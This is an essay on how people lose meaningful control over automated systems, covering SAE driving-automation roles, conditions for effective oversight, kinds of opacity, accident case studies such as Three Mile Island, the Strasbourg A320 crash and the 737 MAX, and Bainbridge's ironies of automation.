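# Passengers and active participants: how people lose agency in systems they cannot understand

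## Drivers, passengers and the people in between

Automated systems fly aircraft, steer cars, trade shares and read medical scans. Most of them still have a person formally in charge, such as a pilot, driver, doctor or supervisor. That person may be unable to tell what the system is doing, or may know but be unable to change it in time, and may still have to answer for the outcome. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have dealt with this problem in aviation and nuclear power for decades. Lawmakers have since taken it up too, and the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee AI systems in high-risk uses. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so.

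### One seat, several roles

The clearest vocabulary for the problem comes from cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016 by engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The levels differ in who performs the "dynamic driving task", which covers the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road in traffic, but not choosing the destination.

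SAE International, an association of engineers, gives anyone inside the vehicle one of three roles. A driver (Levels 0 to 2) performs some or all of the driving task in real time. A passenger (Levels 4 and 5) has "no role in the operation of that vehicle". At Level 3, the car does all the driving within set limits, but its design depends on a fallback-ready user, a qualified person who will take over when the system issues a request or when something on the car evidently fails. This user need not supervise the car, but must stay able to drive and receptive to the request.

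Where someone sits in a car does not determine their role. In SAE International's main example, someone drives to a freeway, switches on a Level 4 feature that handles high-speed freeway driving, and switches it off to take the exit. They go from driver to passenger and back to driver without leaving the driver's seat. If they fall asleep and miss the handover, the system brings the car to a safe stop. With a Level 3 feature, they would be a fallback-ready user instead of a passenger, and the design relies on them staying awake to take over. Someone in the back seat counts as a driver if they hold down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself, watching for a dog in its path and ready to release the button.

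SAE International assigns these roles according to a feature's design, regardless of how the person behaves. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on is still the driver, and a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep is still the fallback-ready user. The manufacturer sets the level according to what it intends the feature to do, and no set of tests could determine the level conclusively. This is sensible for classifying products, since a feature's level should not change when its user falls asleep. But the label then describes the role a person should play, which may be quite different from the role they can play. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how users, manufacturers and policymakers work with SAE's J3016 taxonomy and found that it does not match what these groups understand and need, though they add that a clearly better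 one is hard to devise.

For systems in general, it is more useful to classify people by what they can actually do. A passenger, in this wider sense, is someone whom a system carries along and who has no working role in what it does, whatever their formal title. An active participant understands the system's state and likely responses well enough to change what it does deliberately and in time. A standby operator does not run the system while it works but must take over when it fails or asks them to. Researchers have studied the particular difficulties of this job for about forty years. A Level 3 user who is asleep is formally a standby operator but is actually a passenger. Being a passenger, on a train for example, is not bad in itself, though the writer Matthew Crawford and the computer scientist Stuart Russell have both warned of people at large becoming passengers. It becomes a problem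 when an organisation counts a passenger as a safeguard.

### What taking part requires

To be an active participant, a person needs four things:

1. authority to act, so that the system and the organisation around it respond to what the person does;
2. a current picture of the system's state;
3. a mental model (an internal picture of how the system works) good enough to predict what an intervention will do;
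4. the skill and the time to carry the intervention out.

In control theory, a system has a state *x*, takes inputs *u* and produces outputs *y*. The state at one moment and all inputs from then on determine the outputs that follow. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), writing about safety management, name four necessary conditions for successful control. The controller needs a model of the system to predict what an input will do. The system must be observable, so that the controller can determine *x*, and controllable, so that *u* can move *x* to the desired state. There must also be a preference function that ranks the outcomes.

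In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw on philosophy, law and psychology to reach a similar set of conditions. They argue that human oversight is effective if and only if the overseer has causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation ("epistemic access"), self-control and fitting intentions. Like Wahlström and Rollenhagen, they include wanting the right outcome. This matters for good oversight, but it doesn't distinguish participants from passengers, because wanting to stop a machine doesn't enable a passenger to do so, and someone who could stop it but can't be bothered is still a participant, though a bad one.

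Epistemic access also includes knowing both what the system is doing now and how it would respond to an action, and a person can know one without the other. In the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's account, summarised in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, a controller uses a model of the process to decide what to do, and accidents often occur when that model is incorrect. Her list of unsafe actions includes potentially safe commands that come too early or too late, which is a good reason to count time among the conditions.

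Each condition can fail while the other three hold. Authority, for example, is missing when a worker beside a factory robot sees the arm swing the wrong way, knows that stopping it would help and presses the stop button in time, but the button is broken. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option. Organisations can produce the same effect even when the equipment works. An admissions officer may have the right to overrule an AI tool's ranking of applicants, but if the committee routinely ignores such objections, the officer has no real power to change the outcome.

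A person can lose track of what a system is doing because their attention drifts. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. The overseer has a working stop command, knows how the vehicles behave and could respond within seconds, but may have been unaware for the past ten minutes that one of them is standing on a railway crossing.

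When a system is updated, the user's mental model can stay anchored to the earlier version, as Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) point out in *Update Opacity*. Gaube and colleagues describe a hospital tool that analyses head CT scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability score. Suppose a radiologist has used it for a year and has learned which scores to take seriously, and the supplier then retrains it. She can still see every score, overrule it and read the scan herself. But if she lowers the alert threshold to catch smaller bleeds, as she did last year, she cannot predict whether she will get three extra alerts a day or three hundred. The supplier may well have documented the change, but a clinician in the middle of acute care has no realistic chance to read the document.

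High-frequency trading is the standard example of a system that leaves people too little time to act. Wood and Rebera (2026) note in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that no human is fast enough to intervene in it. A supervisor may have a kill switch, a live screen and a thorough grasp of the algorithm, but the damaging orders will still go through before they can react. People can also have enough time but lack the skill: someone who has not driven for ten years gets little from a full minute's warning on an icy road. Wood and Rebera apply the point to people "in the loop", who must approve a step before the system proceeds, and people "on the loop", who watch it run and may step in. Neither position guarantees that the person is able to intervene as required.

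### Why a brake gives less than a steering wheel

People can have more or less authority over a system. Some automated vehicles have no controls for a driver, though SAE International allows that their passengers might have an emergency stop lever. Pulling it ends the ride, but the automation still determines whether the vehicle moves onto the shoulder, if there is one, or stops in its path. In control theory terms, the passenger's input *u* has a single value, available once. Steering gives a driver a range of inputs at every moment, so the driver can match the response to the danger and correct it a second later. Each small correction also shows the driver how the vehicle responds, which keeps the driver's picture and model up to date, whereas someone who pulls a lever once a year learns almost nothing.

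A brake also helps only where stopping is safe, and even when a user asks for the wheel, the car may have to delay handing it over. SAE International gives the example of a Level 4 car in a high-speed convoy with small gaps between vehicles. If the user asks to drive, the system may first leave the convoy, because a human may not be able to drive safely that close to other vehicles. On a tight curve, it may hand over gradually as the user's steering shows they have re-engaged. A Level 3 car, however, should hand over on request, because its user has to respond to failures the system may not be monitoring, such as a broken suspension part.

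A brake is still useful. A person beside a factory robot may need no power beyond a working stop button, and a passenger with a brake lever still has some authority. SAE International deliberately avoids the everyday word "control", partly because "does not have control" can wrongly suggest that a person has lost all authority.

### What people cannot find out

The current picture and the mental model both depend on what a person can learn about the system. A system is opaque to a person who cannot find out what it is doing, or why, with the access, knowledge and time they have. In an influential 2016 paper on machine learning, Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources, which call for different remedies. The first is secrecy. The maker of the CT tool may refuse to name the hospitals whose scans it used to train the tool, and disclosure would fix that. The second is a lack of technical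 training. A radiologist who receives the full technical file may be unable to follow it, and would then need a course rather than further disclosure. The third is scale and complexity, which prevent even experts who have the file and can read it from understanding the system.

*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, an essay on the history of the idea, treats this last kind as a variant of the philosopher Paul Humphreys's notion of epistemic opacity. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) defines opacity relative to a person and a time. A process is epistemically opaque to someone who, at that time, does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* opaque to someone whose nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose computations are too fast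 and complex for any person or group to reproduce.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never makes clear what the relevant elements of a simulation are, and that they are hard to specify. If they are a few large steps, a scientist can know something about all of them, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that it is difficult for humans to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. This definition suits the question of participation better. To decide whether to overrule the CT tool, the radiologist needs to understand well enough why it gave this scan its score, which can be more or less difficult. She does not need to know the millions of multiplications inside the tool.

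Wood and Rebera call a system opaque *in practice* when a human could understand it in principle but it has too many connections to examine fully, or when developers retrain it so often that each version is obsolete before anyone has finished reviewing it. A system is opaque *in principle* when no user or developer is in a position to understand it, for example because it can rewrite its own program during operation and nobody can be certain afterwards which code was running. They hold that virtually all systems that learn from large datasets are opaque in both ways. On Beisbart's view, opacity comes in degrees, so this classification does not settle how opaque those systems are.

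*Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) classifies opacity by who does not know the reasons for a system's output. Opacity is "shallow" when it affects only the users or the people whom the output concerns, while the institution behind the system could find out the reasons if it wanted to. In "standard" or black-box opacity, the experts do not know the reasons either. In "deep" opacity, even the experts could not possibly find them out.

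With the CT tool, a patient who waits two hours because of a low score may not know that a score exists, though the hospital could tell them. The radiologist knows the score but not the reasons for it. The maker knows when the tool last changed and how it performed in testing, but may be no better able than the radiologist to explain a particular score. A gradual loss of accuracy is nearly invisible to someone who reads one scan at a time but much clearer to a developer with months of results, so Gaube and colleagues argue for a slower, "systemic" layer of oversight in addition to the person who checks individual outputs.

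Information about a system can exist without helping the people who use it. Ferrario and Hatherley list three ways users can remain uninformed about a change to a system. The first is that nobody recorded the change in a usable form. The second is that the record is in another department, or deep in technical documentation that no one can consult before a decision is due. The third is that the user has the record but cannot understand it.

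### What the person grasps and what the machine does

Human-factors researchers call a person's current picture "situation awareness". The concept, which the engineer Mica Endsley set out in 1988, has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Suppose the CT tool also sets the order of the surgical team's patient list. The radiologist perceives a bright patch on the scan and a low score beside it. She understands that the patch is fresh blood and that the tool has missed it. She anticipates that the bleeding may spread and that the low score will put the patient near the bottom of the list. This last step requires a mental model of the tool as well as medical knowledge. A colleague who reads the scan just as well but does not realise that the tool orders the list may write a correct report that nobody opens for hours.

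In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens similarly divided the work a machine can do into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can do a little or a lot at each stage, as versions of the CT tool illustrate.

| Stage | The tool does a little | The tool does a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Marks new head scans in the radiologist's list | Selects which images the radiologist sees |
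| Analysing it | Highlights suspect regions | Reports "bleeding" or "no bleeding" |
| Choosing an action | Suggests several levels of urgency | Sets the urgency, with no veto |
| Carrying it out | Drafts a message to the surgical team | Calls the team in |

The degree of automation depends on how many stages the machine covers and how much authority it has in each. Other things equal, it is higher if a tool does more within a stage or reaches a later one. This orders tools without measuring how far apart they are, and it cannot order every pair. A tool that reports a finding and calls in the surgeons automates more than one that only reports the finding. But nobody can rank a tool that settles the diagnosis and stops there against one that only highlights regions and then suggests an urgency, because there is no common scale for weighing more work at an early stage against less work at a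 later one. SAE International treats even its own level numbers as names for divisions of labour rather than a ranking, and does not consider Level 4 "better" than Level 3.

A person can remain an active participant in a highly automated system. A radiologist whose tool calls in the surgeons on its own is still a participant if she sees the call go out, knows what would happen if she cancelled it, and has a minute to do so. Her colleague may have a simpler tool that only selects which images to display, and may work hard all day on everything that follows. But the colleague is a passenger with respect to the images the tool leaves out, because nobody can use their authority to overrule the tool on scans they never see.

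## How machines hide their state and their rules from the people running them

Operators can also have plenty of information and the authority to act on it, and still make matters worse because what they see does not match what the machine is doing. Accident investigations show that a display may indicate the command sent instead of its result, one control may have two meanings, automation may hide a fault by correcting for it, and a manufacturer may leave a function out of the manual. Systems that learn from data add another problem, because nobody ever wrote down their rules.

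### A light wired to the command

Shortly after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, the pressure rose, and a relief valve opened, as designed. Within seconds the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction, and the pressure fell. The valve should have closed thirteen seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for two hours and 22 minutes.

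The control panel's light for this valve depended on the electrical signal to the valve, not on the valve's position. When the power that opened the valve went off, the light looked the same as if the valve had closed, and the operators concluded that it had. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of cooling water escaped, over a third of what the system held. Some left through the valve and some through a drain line that the operators were using because they thought the system had too much water.

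They thought so because of a second reading, the water level in the pressuriser. This tank, where the relief valve sat, keeps the cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. The operators used its level to judge how much water was in the whole system, which normally works. But with the valve open, the pressure dropped so far that water began to boil inside the reactor, and the steam pushed water up into the tank. The level in the tank rose while the core was being uncovered. The operators had been trained to avoid filling the system completely, because that makes pressure hard to control. So when two emergency pumps started automatically and poured in about 1,000 gallons a minute, an operator shut one down and cut the other back, leaving less than 100 gallons a minute. If they had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

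Other instruments did show signs of the leak. The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and under one emergency procedure 200°F indicated an open valve. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, so the operators were used to readings near 200, and the shift supervisor thought the extra heat was left over from the valve's brief opening. Water was also collecting on the floor of the containment building. Over 100 alarms had gone off, the printer that logged them was running more than two hours late, and some of the important indicators were on the back of the control panel. An operator who considered the falling pressure, the hot pipe and the water together could have worked out that the valve was open. These signs should have made the operators ask whether it was, but the light seemed to show that it had closed.

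The readings and the training deserve much of the blame for the mistake made by the four men on shift, because another crew had already made the same mistake from the same readings. Eighteen months earlier, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the same kind of valve had stuck open, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water as the pressuriser level rose. That incident had few consequences because the reactor was running at only 9% power and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor's manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but neither told other plants what the operators should have done.

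### One knob, two meanings

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg in cloud. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died. The aircraft had begun its descent at the right place, but far too steeply.

The FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, an entry in the US aviation regulator's accident library, describes an autopilot with two ways to descend. In vertical speed mode the pilot set a rate in feet per minute, and in flight path angle mode an angle in degrees. Both modes used the same knob and small window, and a push-button switched between them. The window showed vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute, so a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33". A descent angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3". A label near the number showed which mode was active.

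The captain had briefed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. What each setting does follows from simple trigonometry, taking 140 knots as a round figure for the speed over the ground:

- 140 knots is about 14,180 feet per minute of forward travel.
- At an angle of 3.3 degrees, the aircraft loses 14,180 × tan 3.3° ≈ 820 feet per minute.
- At a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute, its path slopes down at arctan(3,300 / 14,180) ≈ 13 degrees.

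So the same two digits give a descent four times as fast. The aircraft left 5,000 feet and hit the mountain about 45 seconds later, at about 2,620 feet. On the intended path, it would have lost around 600 feet in that time.

The investigators could not establish the reason for the high descent rate with any certainty, according to *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993), a chapter of the French Commission of Investigation's official report. They called one group of explanations "quite probable". It included both a mix-up over the mode and a wrongly set value, for instance if a pilot mechanically dialled in the figures from the briefing. They considered a fault in the control panel very improbable. A later chapter, *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993), describes confusion between the two modes in particular as probable. According to the FAA's summary,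 the investigators called the error "highly probable", which is stronger than their own wording.

They were much more certain that the crew failed to notice the result. The instruments showed the descent rate, the nose-down attitude and the rising speed. But the pilots had changed their approach plan late, and the controller's guidance had not lined them up with the runway in time, so they suddenly had a lot to do. Both concentrated on the aircraft's sideways path and left its descent to the autopilot. The pilots also skipped many of the prescribed call-outs and checks, and the aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, which might have alerted them in time.

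The captain had flown only 162 of his 8,806 hours on the A320, but he had caught a similar problem six weeks before. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), he was flying another A320 when its descent steepened to 5,000 feet per minute, and he overrode the autopilot and levelled off. Nobody ever explained that incident, but he could evidently recognise an abnormal descent when he was watching for one.

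Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, mention two earlier incidents of this error, in which crews meant to descend at three degrees but got the vertical speed mode instead. At Gatwick in 1988, the pilot broke off the approach in response to a ground proximity warning. At San Diego in 1990, the pilot recognised the error after about ten seconds.

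They then reproduced the situation in a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Twelve airline pilots flew a series of approaches in angle mode, calling out their settings to an experimenter who acted as co-pilot. On the fourth approach the experimenter secretly engaged vertical speed mode, so the aircraft descended at 3,200 feet per minute instead of at an angle of 3.2 degrees. One pilot noticed at once and asked for the right mode. Another took over after losing about 1,500 feet. Six took over only after losing about 2,800 feet, when they were about 500 feet above the ground and would already have hit the mountain at Strasbourg. The other four flew into the ground.

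All twelve said the descent had confused and worried them, but only one worked out the cause before the simulation ended. Some tried to set a slightly shallower angle without noticing that the autopilot was now controlling the rate of descent instead. Changing 3.2 to 2.5, for example, would still have left them descending at 2,500 feet per minute.

The experiment probably overstates how often a trained A320 crew would miss the error. None of the twelve pilots had flown an A320 or used a head-up display, which projects flight data onto glass in front of the windscreen. The researchers had also misled them about the purpose of the test so that they would look outside for the runway. Someone else selected the wrong mode, so the results show how pilots detect the error but little about how often they make it. Still, the pilots averaged 9,800 flight hours, and experience made no significant difference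 to when they reacted.

### A formal test for mode confusion

Mode confusion means acting as if the machine were in one operating mode when it is in another. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline cockpits in the 1990s, described how automation makes the problem worse. A simple device changes mode only when the user changes it, but a modern autopilot can also switch modes by itself, for example when it reaches a set altitude. The pilots then have to keep track of changes that neither of them made.

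In 2002, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published work that turned the idea into something an engineer can check. They describe the machine as a set of states and list what each input does in each state. They then write down what the user can see and what the manual teaches, and search for points where the machine's behaviour differs from what the user expects.

Let *d*(*x*) be what the display shows when the machine is in state *x*, and let *f*(*x*, *u*) be what the machine does in that state when the operator gives it the input *u*. Under the test, the display is inadequate if there are two states *x*₁ and *x*₂ with *d*(*x*₁) = *d*(*x*₂), and some input *u* for which *f*(*x*₁, *u*) and *f*(*x*₂, *u*) differ in a way that matters to the operator's task. A display can safely leave out the many differences that don't matter to the task. For example, if two identical backup computers respond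 in the same way, a pilot need not know which one is running.

| State of the machine | What the indicator shows | What the operator does | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve closed | Power to the valve is off | Cuts back the emergency pumps | The core stays under water |
| Relief valve stuck open | Power to the valve is off | Cuts back the emergency pumps | The core loses its water |
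| Autopilot in angle mode | "-3.3", label FPA | Engages the descent | About 820 feet per minute |
| Autopilot in vertical speed mode | "-33", label VS | Engages the descent | 3,300 feet per minute |

The relief valve light fails the test because the operators could not have told a closed valve from a stuck one, however carefully they studied the light. The A320 panel passes, since the label and the decimal point differ between the two modes. (Johnson and Pritchett report that the window showed "-32" in both modes, without the decimal point. If they are right, only the label differed, but the panel still passes.) The panel also seems to have met the certification condition that the FAA quotes, which required the aircraft to indicate the active mode to the crew by some means other than the position of the selection button.

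So the test detects displays that lack the necessary information, but it misses displays where that information is easy to overlook. One remedy is to define *d*(*x*) as what a busy pilot takes in at a glance. If the pilot takes in only the two digits, the panel fails the test. The French investigators made a similar criticism. Autopilot modes appeared as small groups of letters and numbers that a pilot had to look at directly and decode, and the Commission of Investigation thought that a crew could get a wrong picture of the automation from a quick look. Airbus later changed the window to show four digits for a vertical speed, so that "-33" became "-3300". The captain's head-up display, which Johnson and Pritchett think he was probably using, did not show the autopilot mode.

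### Correcting a fault until it is too late

At Three Mile Island and Strasbourg, some instruments showed abnormal readings from early on, but automation can also keep readings normal while a fault gets worse. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that an automatic controller can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting its effects, so no trend is visible until the process is beyond control.

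Suppose an automatic valve keeps the water in a tank at a fixed level. The factory draws 60 litres a minute, and the valve can supply up to 100. A leak starts and grows by one litre a minute every minute. The controller keeps opening the valve further to compensate, so the level gauge does not move for 40 minutes. Then the valve is fully open and the level begins to fall, at first so slowly that it looks like a minor disturbance. By the time an operator reacts, the leak exceeds 40 litres a minute and the valve has no spare capacity. Someone filling the tank by hand would have noticed within minutes that they had to keep opening the valve.

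The level gauge is inadequate by the formal test during those 40 minutes. It shows the same reading for a sound tank and a leaking one, but if the operator switches to manual and sets the valve to its usual position, the sound tank stays full and the leaking one drains. The valve's position would have revealed the leak, so the operator needs to see how much the controller is compensating as well as the result.

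In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one of its four engines high over the Pacific. The autopilot held the wings level by turning the control wheel further and further against the uneven thrust. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. US investigators concluded that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control, although they mainly blamed the captain for not monitoring his instruments.

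Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. She was arguing against "graceful degradation", a quality engineers often praise, in which performance declines gradually instead of collapsing. This is a strength in a person, but it can make a machine's failure harder to detect. However, a controller that shut off at the first sign of trouble would leave people with many problems it could have solved. An obvious failure doesn't guarantee a good recovery either. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France 447 disconnected as soon as its speed readings failed, and the aircraft still crashed.

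### A function missing from the manual

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and in some conditions these tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added a piece of software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, explains how the original version worked:

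1. MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted.
2. If a sensor reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse this movement with the trim switches on their control wheels.
4. If the reading was still too high five seconds after they had done so, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

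The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by its Democratic staff, notes that the aircraft had two of these sensors but MCAS relied on only one. One bad sensor was therefore enough to set it off.

When Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, its left sensor was reading about 20 degrees higher than its right one. Over about six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew trimmed it back up each time, but only partly countered the last few pushes. All 189 people on board died. Indonesian investigators found that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training contained any information about MCAS, The Phnom Penh Post reported.

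Boeing had assumed that this would not matter because pilots already knew a procedure for a "runaway" stabiliser, in which they set two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. It expected them to recognise continuous, unintended nose-down movement as a runaway, whatever the cause, and follow the procedure. But MCAS did not move the stabiliser continuously. It stopped when the pilots used their trim switches and started again five seconds later, so each correction seemed to work for a moment. A pilot who did not know about MCAS had no reason to expect the nose to be pushed down again. Degani and Heymann's method also covers this kind of mismatch, because it checks the machine against the manual for behaviour that the manual leaves out.

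The simulator tests that supported Boeing's assumption left out most of what the Lion Air crew faced. The testers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but they did not simulate a faulty sensor. On the real flight, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings differ. The Indonesian report also found that Boeing assumed a crew would respond correctly within three seconds and never tested repeated MCAS activations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

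A different crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. According to the House Transportation Committee, a third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the other two what to do. The NTSB describes how the captain set the switches to cutout, then back to normal, and then to cutout again when the problem returned almost immediately. This was in effect an experiment, and it showed that the trouble was in the electric trim. The crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand, without needing to know that MCAS existed.

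People can control a machine without knowing all its functions if they can try things and see what changes. The earlier crew had an extra person to help think the problem through, which the next crew did not. The next crew also did not learn what the earlier crew had discovered, because the earlier captain's entry in the maintenance log listed several warnings but did not mention the stabiliser or the cutout switches.

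The second crash is harder to attribute to missing information, because the crew apparently knew the remedy but did not have the time or strength to make it work. By the time Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, US regulators had issued an emergency directive in response to the Lion Air accident (FAA, 2022). When a sensor failed and MCAS activated, the crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold it level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder logged two short electric trim inputs, a sign that the switches were no longer set to cutout. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

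The Lion Air pilots' ignorance came from the simplest kind of opacity, which disclosure can fix. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the House committee's report names five factors behind the failures of the 737 MAX, including a "culture of concealment," production pressure, and faulty assumptions about design and performance.

### Rules that nobody wrote

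Boeing's engineers could have described MCAS in a page because they had written its rules. When a system learns from data, its developers choose the training data and the goal, but training produces the rule that links a camera image to braking, and that rule consists of a very large number of numerical weights. Nobody can list the system's states and responses in a table like the one above, so nobody can run the formal test on it in full.

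For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 people in the United States who had owned a car with advanced driver assistance for at least six months. Twelve drove Teslas. Most of the systems required constant supervision, so their drivers were supposed to be active participants. To make sense of what their cars did, the interviewees had developed "folk theories", informal explanations based on experience instead of technical knowledge.

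Some of these theories give opposite explanations. One driver thought his car stopped in busy streets because it had too many moving things to deal with. Another, who had driven across Montana and North Dakota, believed his car's system cut out on empty roads because it had too little to deal with. Both could be right, since they drove different cars in different places, but neither had a way to find out. A third driver had seen his car swerve around a deer and then drive straight through large boxes and potholes, and concluded that it could detect some kinds of objects but not others.

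A theory like this can be useful even if it is false. The driver who thought sensory overload caused the car's trouble on busy streets has good reason to take the wheel in a crowd, whatever the real cause. Several interviewees had worked out where their cars tended to fail, such as at roundabouts, in heavy rain and near roadworks. One had learned at a construction site that the car followed the painted line even where the line ran under a concrete barrier. He now knew to take over whenever he saw this, a rule that works even if he doesn't know how the car processes images.

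The drivers could not explain "phantom braking", in which a car slows sharply for no visible reason. One guessed that an optical illusion made the road look like a hole, and another suspected the shadows of overpasses. To the driver, a road where the car brakes looks the same as one where it doesn't. This fits the pattern the formal test describes, except that here nobody can say what the hidden difference is. That difference may also change over time, since one driver spoke of the "latest bout" of phantom braking, which Perry and Ammari think may reflect software updates.

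The drivers had almost no way to check their ideas. Only one could obtain her car's data logs, because California law gives residents a right to their data, and she had never looked at them before the researchers asked. Another driver regularly pressed a button to send the manufacturer a recording when his car jerked at the gravel road to his house. An update eventually improved the car's behavior there, but he never learned whether his reports had contributed. Drivers also had to learn the settings by trial and error, because profiles with names such as "Chill" and "Mad Max" came with no explanation of what each one changed.

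The study interviewed only 16 volunteers, 13 of them men and many recruited through social media and at charging stations, so it cannot show how common these beliefs are. Perry and Ammari also had no access to the cars' software and could not say which theories were correct. They did not measure whether drivers with better theories intervened sooner. The interviews do show that people can supervise a system for months, think hard about it and still be unable to explain some of its most alarming behaviour.

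### What researchers can read and what users can use

Specialists may understand learned systems better than this suggests. A neural network is made up of "neurons", simple units that each compute a number from the numbers they receive. Researchers have generally thought that a typical neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, and that inspecting neurons one at a time therefore reveals little. They can instead use a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent the activity of many neurons together as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Many of these features correspond to a single recognisable concept. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic used this method to extract millions of features from its language model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

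Results like this weaken the claim that nobody could ever understand such systems. They do not yet show that anyone understands a particular decision, because someone who knows what each part does may still not know how thousands of parts combined to produce one output. The results also concern language models, and it is not yet clear how far they apply to the networks that drive cars. If they do apply, the opacity of those networks would become "shallow" in Müller's sense, meaning that the manufacturer could find out why a car stopped suddenly, even though the driver could not.

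That might change very little for the driver. If engineers traced phantom braking to a group of neurons that respond to the shadows of overpasses, they could retrain the system, which would improve the car but not the driver's understanding of it. Or they could warn drivers that the car may brake under bridges in low sun. Drivers could use that warning, but the analysis itself would not help someone travelling at 75 miles an hour. Bainbridge argued four decades ago that when a computer decides faster and on more factors than a person can, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly.

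An accurate explanation can thus be useless to a driver. The driver at the construction site had no explanation, but he had a useful rule that let him predict where the car would go if he did nothing, and he could see the barrier early enough to steer away.

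## How watching a machine weakens a person's grasp of the situation

The driver at the construction site was watching the road and could predict what his car would do. People who supervise a machine for long periods tend to lose both advantages. Bainbridge explained why in 1983, writing mainly about industrial plants where automatic controllers ran the process and a human operator had to take over in abnormal conditions.

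### The jobs left over

A designer who thinks of operators as unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which Bainbridge says can be "an arbitrary collection of tasks". These tasks almost always include monitoring the automatic system and taking over, or calling someone who can, when it goes wrong.

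People are bad at monitoring when almost nothing happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps, and report the rare occasions when it made a double step. After the first half-hour they missed noticeably more of these. Bainbridge concludes from such experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour. That is somewhat stronger than Mackworth's results, since his watchers still caught about three-quarters of the double steps after two hours. But a plant's automation fails far less often than Mackworth's pointer made a double step.

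The usual remedy for operators' inattention is an alarm, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working, which happens even less often than the faults it is meant to detect. Some plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them write the readings in a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over from an automatic controller is also difficult because a person supervising it has a weaker picture of the process than someone controlling it by hand, whose picture is made up largely of their own recent decisions and what they expect to follow from them. Suppose an operator heating a tank turns the steam down at 9:50 and expects the temperature to level off by 10:05. If it is still rising at 10:10, she knows that something is wrong, even though the reading is within its normal range. A colleague who has been supervising an automatic controller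 would have no such expectation, so the same reading would look normal.

Operators need time to understand what a process is doing. Bainbridge notes that those who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over from a failing controller does not have that time and must act on very little information. The operator's manual skill may also have faded, even though handling the fault takes more skill than usual.

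Bainbridge sums this up as a paradox in which automation gives the operator a task that only someone already in control could do. She makes an exception for failures that happen within seconds and without warning, because even an operator who had been running the process by hand would have no useful picture of what was happening. Her argument applies to slower failures, where knowing the recent history of the process could help.

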